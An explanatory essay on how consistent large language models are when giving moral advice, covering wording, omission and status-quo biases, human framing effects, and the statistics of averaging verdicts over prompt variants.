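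Asking a question in two wordings can separate a model's preference for keeping quiet from its tendency to answer "no". Suppose a model recommends reporting a colleague in 20% of runs when the user asks "Should I report it?", and in 60% when the user asks "Should I keep quiet?", where recommending a report means answering "no". The average of 40% indicates a mild preference for keeping quiet. The tendency to answer "no" shifts the rate by 20 points, down in the first wording and up in the second. A researcher who used only the first wording would see 20% and attribute the low rate entirely to caution.

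The pull towards "no" fails the side-by-side test outright. It may have several sources, and *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) divides it into stance, position, word and verdict components.

Philosophers disagree about whether a preference for inaction is a bias, but the models' version of it is hard to defend. Many philosophers, and most legal systems, treat causing a harm as worse than failing to prevent one. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, reject that distinction. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule. Respect for rules against harming people can't explain a reluctance to do things that break no rule.

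Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 and found that fine-tuning as a chatbot was the likely source of both tendencies. The version that Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed them strongly. The version without fine-tuning didn't, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a chatbot's answers are not enough to detect such biases. That makes sense, because someone who rates the answer to one wording never sees the answer to the other. The models in the study date from 2024, and developers could since have removed the lean to "no" by comparing wordings during training.

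### Who tells the story

Retelling a post in the third person or removing the forum's jargon flipped about a quarter of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. Some of those flips are not clearly mistakes. A first-person account of a quarrel comes from one of the parties, who may have left out the worst details, so a reader can reasonably trust it a little less than an onlooker's account.

A reader who sees both versions knows they tell the same story, so she has to ask how she would have judged each one alone. She can then check the direction of the change. Distrust of a narrator with a stake in the story should make verdicts on the narrator harsher in first-person posts than in third-person ones. It can't justify a change in the opposite direction, or changes in both directions by the same model.

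A tester could also begin both versions with a line stating that one of the people involved had supplied all the facts. Narration would then carry no information about the source, and any remaining flips would be mistakes.

### Existing and new policies

In October 2026, news reports described a study in which chatbots supported a plan about 70% of the time when it was already in place and about 34% of the time when it was new. The study is *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Wynes, Shah and Milardović, which appeared in *Environmental Research Communications*, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

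For ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), researchers wrote 24 scenarios in which cutting emissions conflicts with animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot said no. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot said to keep it. For each scenario, the researchers tried 100 sizes of trade-off, from 1% upwards, and presented each both as a new plan and as an existing policy. They gave 4,800 prompts to each of six chatbots, and another model sorted the 28,800 answers into "proceed", "backtrack" or "unclear". Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

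Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) exaggerated the effect by reporting that the models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course. Support only doubled, from 34% to 70%. The 7.5 is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Even the odds ratio is only about 4.5 when calculated from the overall percentages (0.70/0.30 = 2.33 against 0.34/0.66 = 0.52). The higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares answers to the same scenario from the same chatbot, since such models usually produce larger odds ratios than pooled percentages do.

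Whether this is a mistake depends on what the adviser can infer from a policy being "already in place". People make plans around existing rules, and repealing one disappoints them. People also know that an existing policy can work at all, and someone once had reasons for adopting it. A reader could name any of these reasons, and they all support a shift in the direction the verdicts moved. In the University of Waterloo release, Wynes allowed that favouring the status quo might be very good for other things, such as proven medical advice.

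But people's expectations, given modest weight, should change the answer only when the policy's advantages and disadvantages are nearly balanced. The researchers varied the trade-off from 1% to 100%, one percentage point at a time, so most of the prompts should have been some distance from that balance, yet support still differed by 36 percentage points on average. Expectations therefore probably justify some of the gap but not most of it. A tester could check this by adding a sentence to both versions saying that nobody has yet made plans that depend on the policy.

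The answers in the turbine example could also come from the lean toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Keeping things as they are means answering "no" both to adopting the pause and to repealing it, so a chatbot with this lean would appear to favor the status quo even if it didn't. Asking "Should we keep the policy?" would distinguish the two explanations, because keeping things as they are would then mean answering "yes".

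Wynes and colleagues also found that chatbots were about four times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user who had owned one, a result they called tentative. This difference seems easier to defend, because someone who has owned an electric car knows what it is like and may well have a charger at home.

In 1988, the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser showed the same tendency in people, who are more likely to choose an option when it is described as the current state of affairs. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated one of their experiments with 24 simulated people, who had to divide a budget between highways and car safety. Each version of the task presented a different split as the existing one. All the models used to simulate these people favoured the existing split, though GPT-4o did so less than the others.

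### When either verdict is reasonable

Some cases are so evenly balanced that a sensible person could choose either option. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. The answer was "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%, and most of the remaining responses had no clear answer. Two users who both got a clear answer would have got opposite ones 49% of the time. But philosophers have defended both answers for decades, so it isn't obvious that either user received bad advice.

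Snoswell and colleagues ask that a model be a reasonable agent, rather than that it give the correct answer. A reasonable agent keeps its verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, is consistent across morally similar situations, and makes only reasonable mistakes. GPT-4o's two answers both fall within the acceptable range, but together they fail the consistency requirement.

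Snoswell and colleagues argue that consistency matters even when both answers are acceptable. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they say that people who disagree about morality still have to cooperate, and that they can do so with someone whose responses to reasons they can predict. They add that a justification has value only if the agent would treat the same consideration as binding in similar cases. Suppose the model tells one user to pull the lever because five lives outweigh one, and tells the next not to because nobody may kill with their own hands. Each explanation is reasonable, but a model that relied on either would have given both users the same answer. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed examined whether a model's stated reasons were the basis of its verdicts.

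Tossing a coin is a good way to settle a tie, as long as the person being advised knows that it's a coin. An adviser who says "the reasons are balanced, and I would lean towards pulling the lever" can lean the other way next time without misleading anyone. The mistake is to present a verdict as the conclusion of an argument when a random draw or the wording of the question decided it. By this standard, some of the answers that Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl counted as evasive may have been the best ones, since they discussed how hard the choice was.

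Even when the reasons on each side are closely balanced, a change of verdict is a mistake if it consistently follows the wording of the question. A fair coin comes up heads as often for people who ask "Should I stay?" as for those who ask "Should I leave?". If a model tells most of the first group to leave and most of the second to stay, it is giving weight to wording, which nobody counts as a reason. That weight has the largest effect in close cases.

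### Whether moral truths fit together

A more ambitious defence is that morality contains conflicts, so a model that contradicts itself may be describing it correctly. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) examines the opposite hope, which Queloz finds in a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that all true things are connected in a web while lies don't fit. If that is so, a model could find its own errors by checking which of its claims don't fit with the rest. This works for geography, where anyone who believes both that Paris is west of Prague and that Prague is west of Paris has made a mistake and knows to look for it.

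Queloz doubts that a conflict between two beliefs is always evidence of error in ethics. This doubt draws on value pluralism, which holds that there are many distinct values, that some of them can't all be realised together, and that no common unit exists for weighing one against another. For example, it can be true both that a woman ought to cover for her friend out of loyalty and that she ought not to out of honesty. She still has to decide which value matters more this time, but the other value remains real and leaves her with regret or a reason to make amends.

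Utilitarians think that every apparent moral conflict comes down to a single value, and Kantians think that a duty which gives way was never really a duty. On either view, if a model gives opposite verdicts on the same act, at least one is wrong unless the options tie.

The dispute matters less for rewording than it first appears. Loyalty and honesty conflict in every version of the friend's story, so a pluralist adviser would mention both each time. A model that mentions only loyalty in response to one wording and only honesty in response to another never describes the conflict correctly. Under pluralism, two statements about what the woman ought to do can both be true in light of different values, but this doesn't justify letting the choice between them depend on whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers.

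Pluralism does change what a user can expect from a verdict. Queloz borrows the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either. Careers in philosophy and consulting may be on a par. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, but for most people it wouldn't. The choice depends on which considerations matter more to the person choosing, and Queloz argues that nobody else can make that judgment for them. A model that picks a career for the user makes that judgment anyway, and if rewording the question changes the pick, the pick isn't based on anything the user cares about.

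### The same case and different cases

Consistency across wordings is a different requirement from consistency across cases, but researchers often measure both under the same name. For example, Snoswell and colleagues put papers that compared similar scenarios in the same count as papers that repeated the same question.

Rewording a case doesn't change what happens in it, so a tester can identify a changed verdict as a mistake without any moral theory. Comparing verdicts on two different cases requires a view about which features matter. OpenAI's o1-mini told users to pull the lever in 99.2% of runs and to push the man off the footbridge in 40.1%. Someone who thinks only the number of deaths counts will call that inconsistent, while someone who thinks using a person's body to stop a trolley is worse than redirecting it will call the distinction reasonable. The percentages don't show who is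 right. The 40.1% does reveal a separate problem, that the model gave different answers to the identical footbridge question.

A model can also become inconsistent across questions by accurately copying the majority's answer to each one. Suppose three people consider whether a man's lie was harmful, whether harmful lies are always wrong, and whether his lie was wrong. Ann says yes to all three. Ben thinks the lie was harmful, but that harmful lies can be acceptable and that this one was. Cleo thinks harmful lies are always wrong, but that this one was harmless and acceptable. Each of them is consistent, but the majority answers are that the lie was harmful, that harmful lies are always wrong, and that this lie wasn't wrong. Social choice theorists have studied this sort of result in general form, and Snoswell and colleagues give it as one reason not to treat aggregated human judgments as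 the truth.

It is therefore safer for developers to train a model to give consistent verdicts across wordings of the same case than across different cases. If pluralists are right, training for consistency across different cases may remove real conflicts. Queloz makes this criticism of researchers who filtered a model's moral rules until the rules were consistent.

### People are inconsistent too

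People's moral judgments also shift for poor reasons, and philosophical training doesn't seem to prevent this. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral cases in different orders. One pair contrasted pushing a man to his death with diverting a trolley. The order affected all three groups' judgments to a similar degree. It even affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, although by then they had all read the same cases.

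Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. They also tested a pure change of wording, describing the same policy as either saving some people or letting the rest die. The delay didn't reduce either kind of effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were no more stable than the others.

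Framing effects don't show that human moral judgment is worthless. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had argued from these effects that moral intuitions are unreliable. Demaree-Cotton replied in *Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?* (2016) that reliability depends on how likely the framing is to determine a judgment, and that the experiments suggest most judgments would have been the same anyway. If 70% of one group approve of an act under one description and 50% of another group approve under a different one, the change in description may have altered as few as 20% of the judgments.

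People's judgments may change more than a comparison of two groups shows, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore gave the same people both descriptions of a case in *Moral Framing Effects within Subjects* (2021). In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), they had people judge the same dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart, and some of the ratings changed. People have a noise floor too, so a fair comparison with a model would measure the noise floor of each.

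Some human changes of judgment are also justified. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people about 20 scenarios. In one scenario from their dataset, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Each participant saw only one version of any scenario. Support for breaking the rule rose by 12.2 percentage points when the people at risk were family instead of strangers, by 10.5 when the scenario described the victims' suffering vividly, and by 8.3 when it spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do.

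Some of these changes are easier to justify than others in the side-by-side test. Most people believe they owe more to their families than to strangers, so a reader can easily name that difference. A reader may struggle to say what "to prevent greater loss of life" adds to a story in which killing the leader is already the only way to save the hostages. Most of the 22 models moved in the same direction as people, typically by 5 to 15 points, but the largest group of models reacted most to the spelled-out benefits, which moved people least. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over question forms and option orders, so these shifts come from the context and not the format. A model can also fail by keeping its verdict where people would change theirs, which matters most when the model stands in for survey respondents.

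Human inconsistency is a good reason not to demand perfect stability from a model, but it doesn't excuse the faults that Cheung and colleagues found. They tested people on the same dilemmas, and the people were much less sensitive to the wording than the models and didn't share the models' lean to "no".

### One model's error and many people's errors

Even if a model were only as inconsistent as the average person, its mistakes could do more damage because many people consult the same model. Suppose a woman asks three friends for advice and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority will be wrong only 10.4% of the time. If all three friends instead put her question, in her words, to the same model, and the model consistently answers that wording wrongly, she will hear the same bad answer three times and take this for independent agreement.

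Across a population, the errors of different advisers also partly cancel out. If 1,000 people ask 1,000 different friends whether to report a colleague, some friends will be too cautious and others too bold. But a model that leans towards "no" pushes everyone who asks "Should I report it?" towards not reporting, and most people would probably phrase the question that way.

Human errors aren't fully independent, because people share biases such as omission bias, and a whole town can make the same mistake. Consulting a different chatbot may not help much. According to ScholarPeer, the choice of chatbot accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers in the status quo study, so a rival company's model would often have given the same answer as the first.

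A shared error can at least be fixed in one place. A developer who finds that a model leans towards "no" can correct it for every user in the next version, which nobody could do for the advice people get from their friends. Until then, a user can ask the question both ways. Wynes similarly suggested that people who want advice on a decision ask the chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

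## What averaging over prompt variants removes and what it leaves

To average over prompt variants, researchers put the same case to a model in several wordings and report the average answer. Someone who asks a chatbot both "Should I stay?" and "Should I leave?" can do this on a small scale. The hope is that the effects of wording will cancel out. Some do, but other errors survive any number of variants, and averaging can make them harder to notice because the result looks like a careful measurement.

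### The parts of a verdict

Score an answer 1 if the model supports acting and 0 if it doesn't. A single answer to a single case is then the sum of four parts:

*y* = *c* + *b* + *w* + *e*

The central tendency *c* is the rate at which the model would support acting if nothing about the prompt shifted its answer either way. The directional bias *b* shifts that rate by the same amount in every variant. The wording effect *w* is the amount a particular variant adds or subtracts, and it averages zero over all the variants the researcher might have used. Sampling noise *e* is the random variation in a single sampled response.

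If the researcher picks *V* variants at random and runs each one *R* times, the average comes out at *c* + *b*, give or take an error with variance

σ_w² / *V* + σ_e² / (*V* × *R*)

where σ_w² is the variance of the wording effect and σ_e² is the variance of the noise. Extra runs shrink only the noise term. Extra variants shrink both terms. Neither has any effect on *b*.

Suppose a model supports acting half the time on average, and the wording typically moves that rate by 20 points. If a researcher collects 100 answers using one wording, the result will typically be off by about 20 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. With ten wordings and ten runs of each, the typical error falls to 8 points. With 100 wordings and one run of each, it falls to 5. Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring the noise floor, but they improve an average much less than additional wordings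 do.

*p1* (2026), a study of how to find better standing instructions for mathematics and instruction-following tasks, splits the variance in the same way. It also found that differences between prompts shrink as more test questions are added, because a prompt that helps with one question may hurt with another. Averages over many moral dilemmas hide flips in individual verdicts for the same reason.

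*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on Reddit posts, in which each option expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence. It averaged results over five versions of the prompt and reported the spread. How often a model chose each value varied by only 2.5% of its mean across versions, compared with 9.3% for scores on a standard values questionnaire. But these figures are based on totals over all the questions, which can look stable even when individual answers change, because opposite changes cancel out.

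### The averaged action likelihood

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual way of averaging moral verdicts in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In about half, neither action was clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life.

They started from the "action likelihood", which is the probability that a model's answer expresses a given choice, in whatever words. To estimate it, they drew several answers at temperature 1, sorted them by the action they favoured and counted. They then averaged over question forms:

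*P*(*a*) = Σ_z *p*(*z*) × *P*(*a* | *z*)

Here *P*(*a* | *z*) is the action likelihood under question form *z*, and *p*(*z*) is the weight of that form. Scherrer and colleagues called the weighted average the marginal action likelihood. They gave equal weight to six forms, made from three templates (choose A or B, repeat the preferred action, compare the two), each with the actions in both orders.

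Scherrer and colleagues chose to weight the question forms equally because they had no model of how typical users ask questions, which a natural set of weights would require. They left the choice of weights to the analyst and warned that different weights can lead to different conclusions. The average also depends on how they treated refusals. They excluded refusals and other invalid answers, but if a model gave no valid answer to one of the forms, they entered 50% for that form. A model that supported an action every time under five forms and always refused under the sixth would therefore score 92%.

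Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, adopted the idea but defined the action likelihood as an unweighted sum over all rephrasings of a dilemma. Nobody can compute that sum, so they approximated it by picking rephrasings and option orders at random. This still weights the wordings, because each kind counts in proportion to how many examples of it the researchers happened to write.

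The 1,079 dilemmas used by Jotautaitė and colleagues each had six possible actions, one for each of six moral values such as care, loyalty and sanctity. They asked models about the actions one at a time, in pairs, in threes and all together. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity action when it had alternatives, but agreed with it fairly often when asked about it alone. Llama 3 70B often chose the authority action from a longer list, but rejected it when it stood alone. The researchers call this inconsistency, though some of it may not be, because choosing one action over others doesn't imply that it is acceptable or that the others are not. Randomising the phrasing and the order did not produce one preference that held across the four formats.

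*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* applied the 2023 measure to 22 models, using three question forms, two orders and ten repeats, for a total of 60 answers per scenario. It describes the measure as "invariant" to question form, order and repetition. This is true only in the sense that the average is not based on any single form. Replacing one of the three forms with another could still have changed the average.

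### Biases that cancel and biases that stay

In the formula, *b* is a bias that pushes every variant in the pool the same way. Whether a particular bias does this depends on which variants are in the pool. Counterbalancing means choosing variants so that the bias pushes in opposite directions equally often. The bias then averages out, as a wording effect does.

Suppose a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in the road in pain. A friend who knows how to put it down is waiting for the driver's word. Without any bias, a model would support putting the deer down 50% of the time. But it has the two biases that *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reported. In this example, omission bias lowers that support by 10 percentage points, and a bias towards the word "no" shifts the model's answers 15 points towards "no".

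If the driver asks "Should I tell my friend to do it?", a "yes" supports acting, so both biases reduce support for acting, to 50 − 10 − 15 = 25%. If the driver asks "Should I hold back from telling my friend to do it?", a "no" supports acting, so support is 50 − 10 + 15 = 55%. The mean is 40%. Averaging removes the lean towards "no" but leaves the omission bias unchanged, because the model favours inaction under both questions.

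Counterbalancing also measures the bias it removes, which is half the gap between the two rates, or 15 points. It cannot measure the omission bias that remains, because a model with no omission bias that supported putting the deer down 40% of the time would give the same two figures, 25% and 55%. Asking more pairs of questions like these would not help to tell the two models apart.

To cancel the omission bias as well, the pool needs variants in which doing nothing leads to the opposite result. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built 218 pairs of this kind, including the one about the deer. In one version the friend waits for an instruction. In the other, the friend is about to put the deer down and will do so unless the driver objects. Combining the two situations with the two ways of asking gives four variants:

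| What happens by default | Question | Answer that favours putting the deer down | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend waits | "Should I tell my friend to do it?" | Yes | 50 − 10 − 15 = 25% |
| The friend waits | "Should I hold back from telling my friend?" | No | 50 − 10 + 15 = 55% |
| The friend goes ahead | "Should I stop my friend?" | No | 50 + 10 + 15 = 75% |
| The friend goes ahead | "Should I let my friend do it?" | Yes | 50 + 10 − 15 = 45% |

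The mean of all four is 50%, which is the model's unbiased rate.

Lee and colleagues used only the two questions about stepping in, "tell my friend" and "stop my friend". The average of those is also 50%, so two variants are enough to cancel both biases. They can't show which bias a model has, because doing nothing means answering "no" to both questions. A model with no omission bias and a 25-point lean towards "no" would give the same answers. The eight models in the study answered "no" to both questions in 6% to 55% of cases, and these rates mix the two biases. The rates are also high partly because Lee and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which simulated adherents of different moral theories disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on those scenarios, compared with 12% on the ones they left out.

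Counterbalancing works because the researcher collects answers to both versions of the question. Asking once and telling the model to correct for its own bias would take fewer queries, but when Lee and colleagues asked models to imagine the reversed situation before answering, the models on average answered "no" to both questions more often. Asking for a moral principle first reduced the double "no" but produced more cases of "yes" to both, in which the model chose to intervene whatever the default was.

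Averaging fully cancels a bias only when the rates are far enough from 0% and 100%. If a model's unbiased support is 10% and it leans 15 points towards "no", its measured support would be 25% when "no" means support, but 0% when "no" means opposition, because it can't fall to −5%. The mean would be 12.5% instead of 10%.

The other limit is moral, because reversing a default changes the act as well as the wording. Telling a friend to kill an animal is not the same act as failing to stop him. For anyone who thinks the difference between doing and allowing matters, averaging the two situations combines answers to two different questions. A researcher who cancels the omission bias therefore takes a side against that view. A researcher who leaves the bias in has to disclose that or estimate the bias another way, for example by comparing the model's answers with people's.

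### The choice of pool

Suppose a model supports acting 80% of the time when a question describes the case in full and 40% of the time when it only names the case. If three quarters of the prompt variants are full descriptions, the mean is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70%. If only a quarter are, the same model's mean is 50%. The mean could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on the mix of variants the researcher chose. Adding more variants in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this dependence.

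Something like this happened with GPT-4o and the trolley problem. Under Himmelreich's four wordings, it said "yes" to pulling the lever in 14%, 14%, 100% and 99% of runs. The mean is 57%, which is far from the rate under any single wording. Leaving out the wording that asked whether pulling the lever is permissible, on the ground that this is a different question, lowers the mean to 43%. Keeping all four wordings but excluding refusals and unclear answers, which made up about 70% of the responses to two of the wordings, raises it to 74%. All three choices are defensible, but the second puts GPT-4o against pulling the lever and the other two put it in favor.

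An equally weighted average depends on which variants the researcher counts as separate wordings. In Himmelreich's set, two of the four wordings are identical except for whether "Yes" or "No" comes first. Counting them as one wording would reduce their combined weight from half to a third and raise the mean from 57% to 71%.

The right weights depend on the purpose of the average. To predict the answers users will get, the pool should match the way users write, which a company could estimate from its records. Huang and colleagues had five language models rewrite their prompt to make it "clear and suitable for language models". That pool is reasonable for checking that a result doesn't depend on one researcher's phrasing, but it represents how language models tidy up a prompt, and a worried person may write quite differently.

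### Why twenty variants may be worth three

The variance formula assumed that errors are independent across variants, but they usually aren't, because the same model produces all the answers. If it misunderstands a case or gives too much weight to some detail, it will probably do so under most wordings. In terms of the four parts of a verdict, this is a bias that all variants of a case share but that differs between cases, upwards in some and downwards in others.

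Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two variants, and let each variant's error have variance σ². The mean of *n* variants then has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. Independent variants would have σ² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent variants that the pool is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.3, this is 20 / 6.7, or about three. As *n* grows, the figure approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

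| Number of variants | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.3 | Worth at *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other datasets the best single model beat the majority, and more elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered little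 of the lost accuracy.

Those correlations are between different models, and Kohli did not calculate them for different wordings given to one model. One model's answers to different wordings all come from the same training and parameters, so their errors could well be more closely correlated than those of different models. But changing the answer format can have a very large effect, which would lower the correlation.

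Kohli could calculate the correlation because the 100 labels served as an answer key. Without such a key for moral verdicts, a researcher can measure how far the variants differ from their own average, but not how far that average is from the right answer. An error that all the variants share doesn't show up as spread, so twenty variants that agree closely may all be right or all be wrong in the same way. When their errors are more strongly correlated, the variants agree more closely, which makes the agreement look more reassuring.

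### One person's repeated guesses

Averaging several answers from the same source sometimes improves accuracy, even when the source is a person. In 2008 the psychologists Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports a mean squared error of 555 for first guesses, 638 for second guesses and 508 for the average. In a separate group that waited three weeks before guessing again, averaging reduced the error of the first guess from 542 to 447, about twice the improvement. Steegen and colleagues reproduced the effect with and without the delay.

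The delay presumably helped because people had partly forgotten their first answer, so their errors were less alike. This suggests a pool of varied wordings is better than 20 light edits of one sentence, provided the wordings all ask the same question.

However, asking one person repeatedly improves accuracy only a little. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed 1.2 million guesses from casino visitors in the Netherlands about the number of objects in a giant champagne glass. They divided each error into a bias shared by the whole crowd, a bias peculiar to the person, and random noise. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, while averaging over different people also removes the personal biases. Since the personal biases varied about twice as much as the noise, averaging an infinite number of guesses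 from one person would be only about as accurate as averaging single guesses from one and a half people.

Averaging the crowd's guesses did not remove the bias they shared. In 2015, the geometric mean of more than 400,000 entries, a measure of the typical guess, was 86% too high. The ordinary mean was 911% too high because a few enormous guesses dominated it.

One model answering many prompt variants resembles one person guessing many times, so its bias stays in the average. Its answers may also vary too little for averaging to make a difference. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people trained to estimate the number of asterisks on a screen became so accurate and uniform in their guesses that averaging one person's guesses no longer helped. A model's answers can be just as uniform even when they are inaccurate.

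Vul and Pashler also had an easier problem than anyone who averages moral verdicts, because the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States is known. They could therefore measure how much averaging reduced the error. Someone who averages a model's verdicts on the deer can show that the average is steadier than a single answer, but can't show that it is more accurate, because there is no known figure to compare it with.

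Averaging is also more reliable for numerical estimates than for verdicts. If one guess is 20%, another is 50%, and the true figure is 32%, their average of 35% is closer than either. Even when both guesses are too high, the squared error of their average can't exceed the average of their squared errors. A majority vote between two possible verdicts has no such guarantee. If each of 25 variants independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 85% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 15% of the time, much less often than a single variant. Without an answer key, we can't tell which case applies.

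### Mean, majority and spread

The mean estimates how often a model supports acting. The majority verdict gives one label for each case, which a system needs if it has to choose, but the label is the same whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, when one model grades other models' answers, the most common verdict over several equivalent prompts agrees better with human graders than the verdict from a single prompt. To save money, the researchers trained a small classifier to recognise cases in which rewording would make no difference, which cut the average number of prompts per case from five to two. They found yes-or-no tasks so stable that they recommend a single prompt for those. GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem show that this advice is risky for moral verdicts.

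Neither the mean nor the majority shows whether the variants agreed. Suppose one model supports an action in half of its runs under every wording, while another supports it in every run under three wordings and in none under the other three. Both average 50% support, but the first model's verdict varies between runs with the same wording, while the second's changes only with the wording.

Scherrer and colleagues proposed two more measures to separate these situations. The first is the entropy within each question form, averaged over the forms. With two possible verdicts and base-2 logarithms, it is 1 for the undecided model and 0 for the one that follows the wording. The second is a consistency score, which is 1 when all forms give the same results and falls as the results diverge from their average. It is also 1 for the undecided model and 0 for the other. They found both types of model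 among the weakest of 2023. On scenarios with an obvious answer, OpenAI's smallest models were confident under each form but changed their verdicts with the template and the order of the options, while small models from Google and BigScience were consistently unsure.

Reporting the spread is especially important when the order of options is counterbalanced. A model that always answers "(B)" will support each option half the time when asked in both orders. Its mean of 50% looks like a finely balanced moral view, but the separate figures of 0% and 100% for each order show that it has no view on the question.

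A mean close to 0% or 100% needs less explanation because it leaves the prompt forms little room to differ. If a model supports breaking a rule in 3% of answers over six equally weighted forms, no single form can have a rate above 18%. A mean near 50% can hide much larger differences between forms.

Some of the spread may come from the scoring rather than the model. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that accuracy on standard benchmarks varied much less across paraphrases when a language model judged whether each answer was right. With this scoring, the standard deviation for two older models was between 1 and 2 percentage points. The study concludes that this variability has largely been an artefact of evaluation methods. However, it measured overall accuracy on questions with known answers, and accuracy can stay constant while individual answers change, so the result doesn't show that moral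 verdicts are stable. It is still a good reason to read a sample of the answers before attributing the spread to the wording.

### Majorities that contradict one another

Taking the majority verdict creates another problem when the questions are connected. One model's majorities over prompt variants can contradict one another, just as the majority answers of Ann, Ben and Cleo did about the lie. Suppose a man missed his sister's wedding after telling her "I'll be there if I can", and he now says that he was tired. A model has to judge three claims under each of three prompt variants:

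| | He had promised to come | He had no good reason to stay away | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variant 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Variant 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The model is consistent under every variant, but an adviser that assembled its answer from the majority verdicts would contradict itself.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. They considered rules that accept any combination of consistent individual judgments, give every voter equal weight and treat every claim alike. They proved that no such rule always produces a collective set of judgments that is complete, is consistent and includes everything that follows from it. Their voters were people, such as the judges on a court, but the proof also applies to prompt variants.

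Each way of avoiding the contradiction has a drawback. A researcher can take majorities on the two separate claims and derive the third, which gives "both" and probably a verdict against the brother. Or the researcher can take the majority on the combined claim, which lets him off. List and Pettit also describe a stricter rule that accepts a claim only if its share of the votes exceeds (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of claims. With three claims, the share must exceed two thirds. None of the majorities in the table is that large, so the rule gives no verdict on any claim. An honest adviser could then report that the case is unsettled.

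The contradiction appears only when someone rounds each average to a yes or a no, so keeping the averages also avoids it. The three claims have support of 67%, 67% and 33%. These figures are consistent as probabilities, because two claims that are each 67% likely could both be true as little as 33% of the time. If the model is consistent under each variant, and the researcher uses the same variants and weights for every claim, the averages can never conflict in this way.

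### When an average is defensible

An average over variants means little unless they are all versions of the same question, so "Should I pull the lever?" cannot be mixed with "Is it permissible to pull the lever?". The side-by-side test for mistaken changes of verdict can also be used to decide which variants to average together. If a careful reader can name a morally relevant difference between two variants, they belong in separate averages.

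The researcher should also fix the pool, the weights and the treatment of refusals before seeing any results, because choosing them afterwards can bias the average even when the researcher is honest. Suppose wordings move a model's support for acting by about 20 points around a true average of 50%. Someone who tries ten wordings and keeps the five that give the most support will report about 65% on average, even if they sincerely believe the other five were badly phrased.

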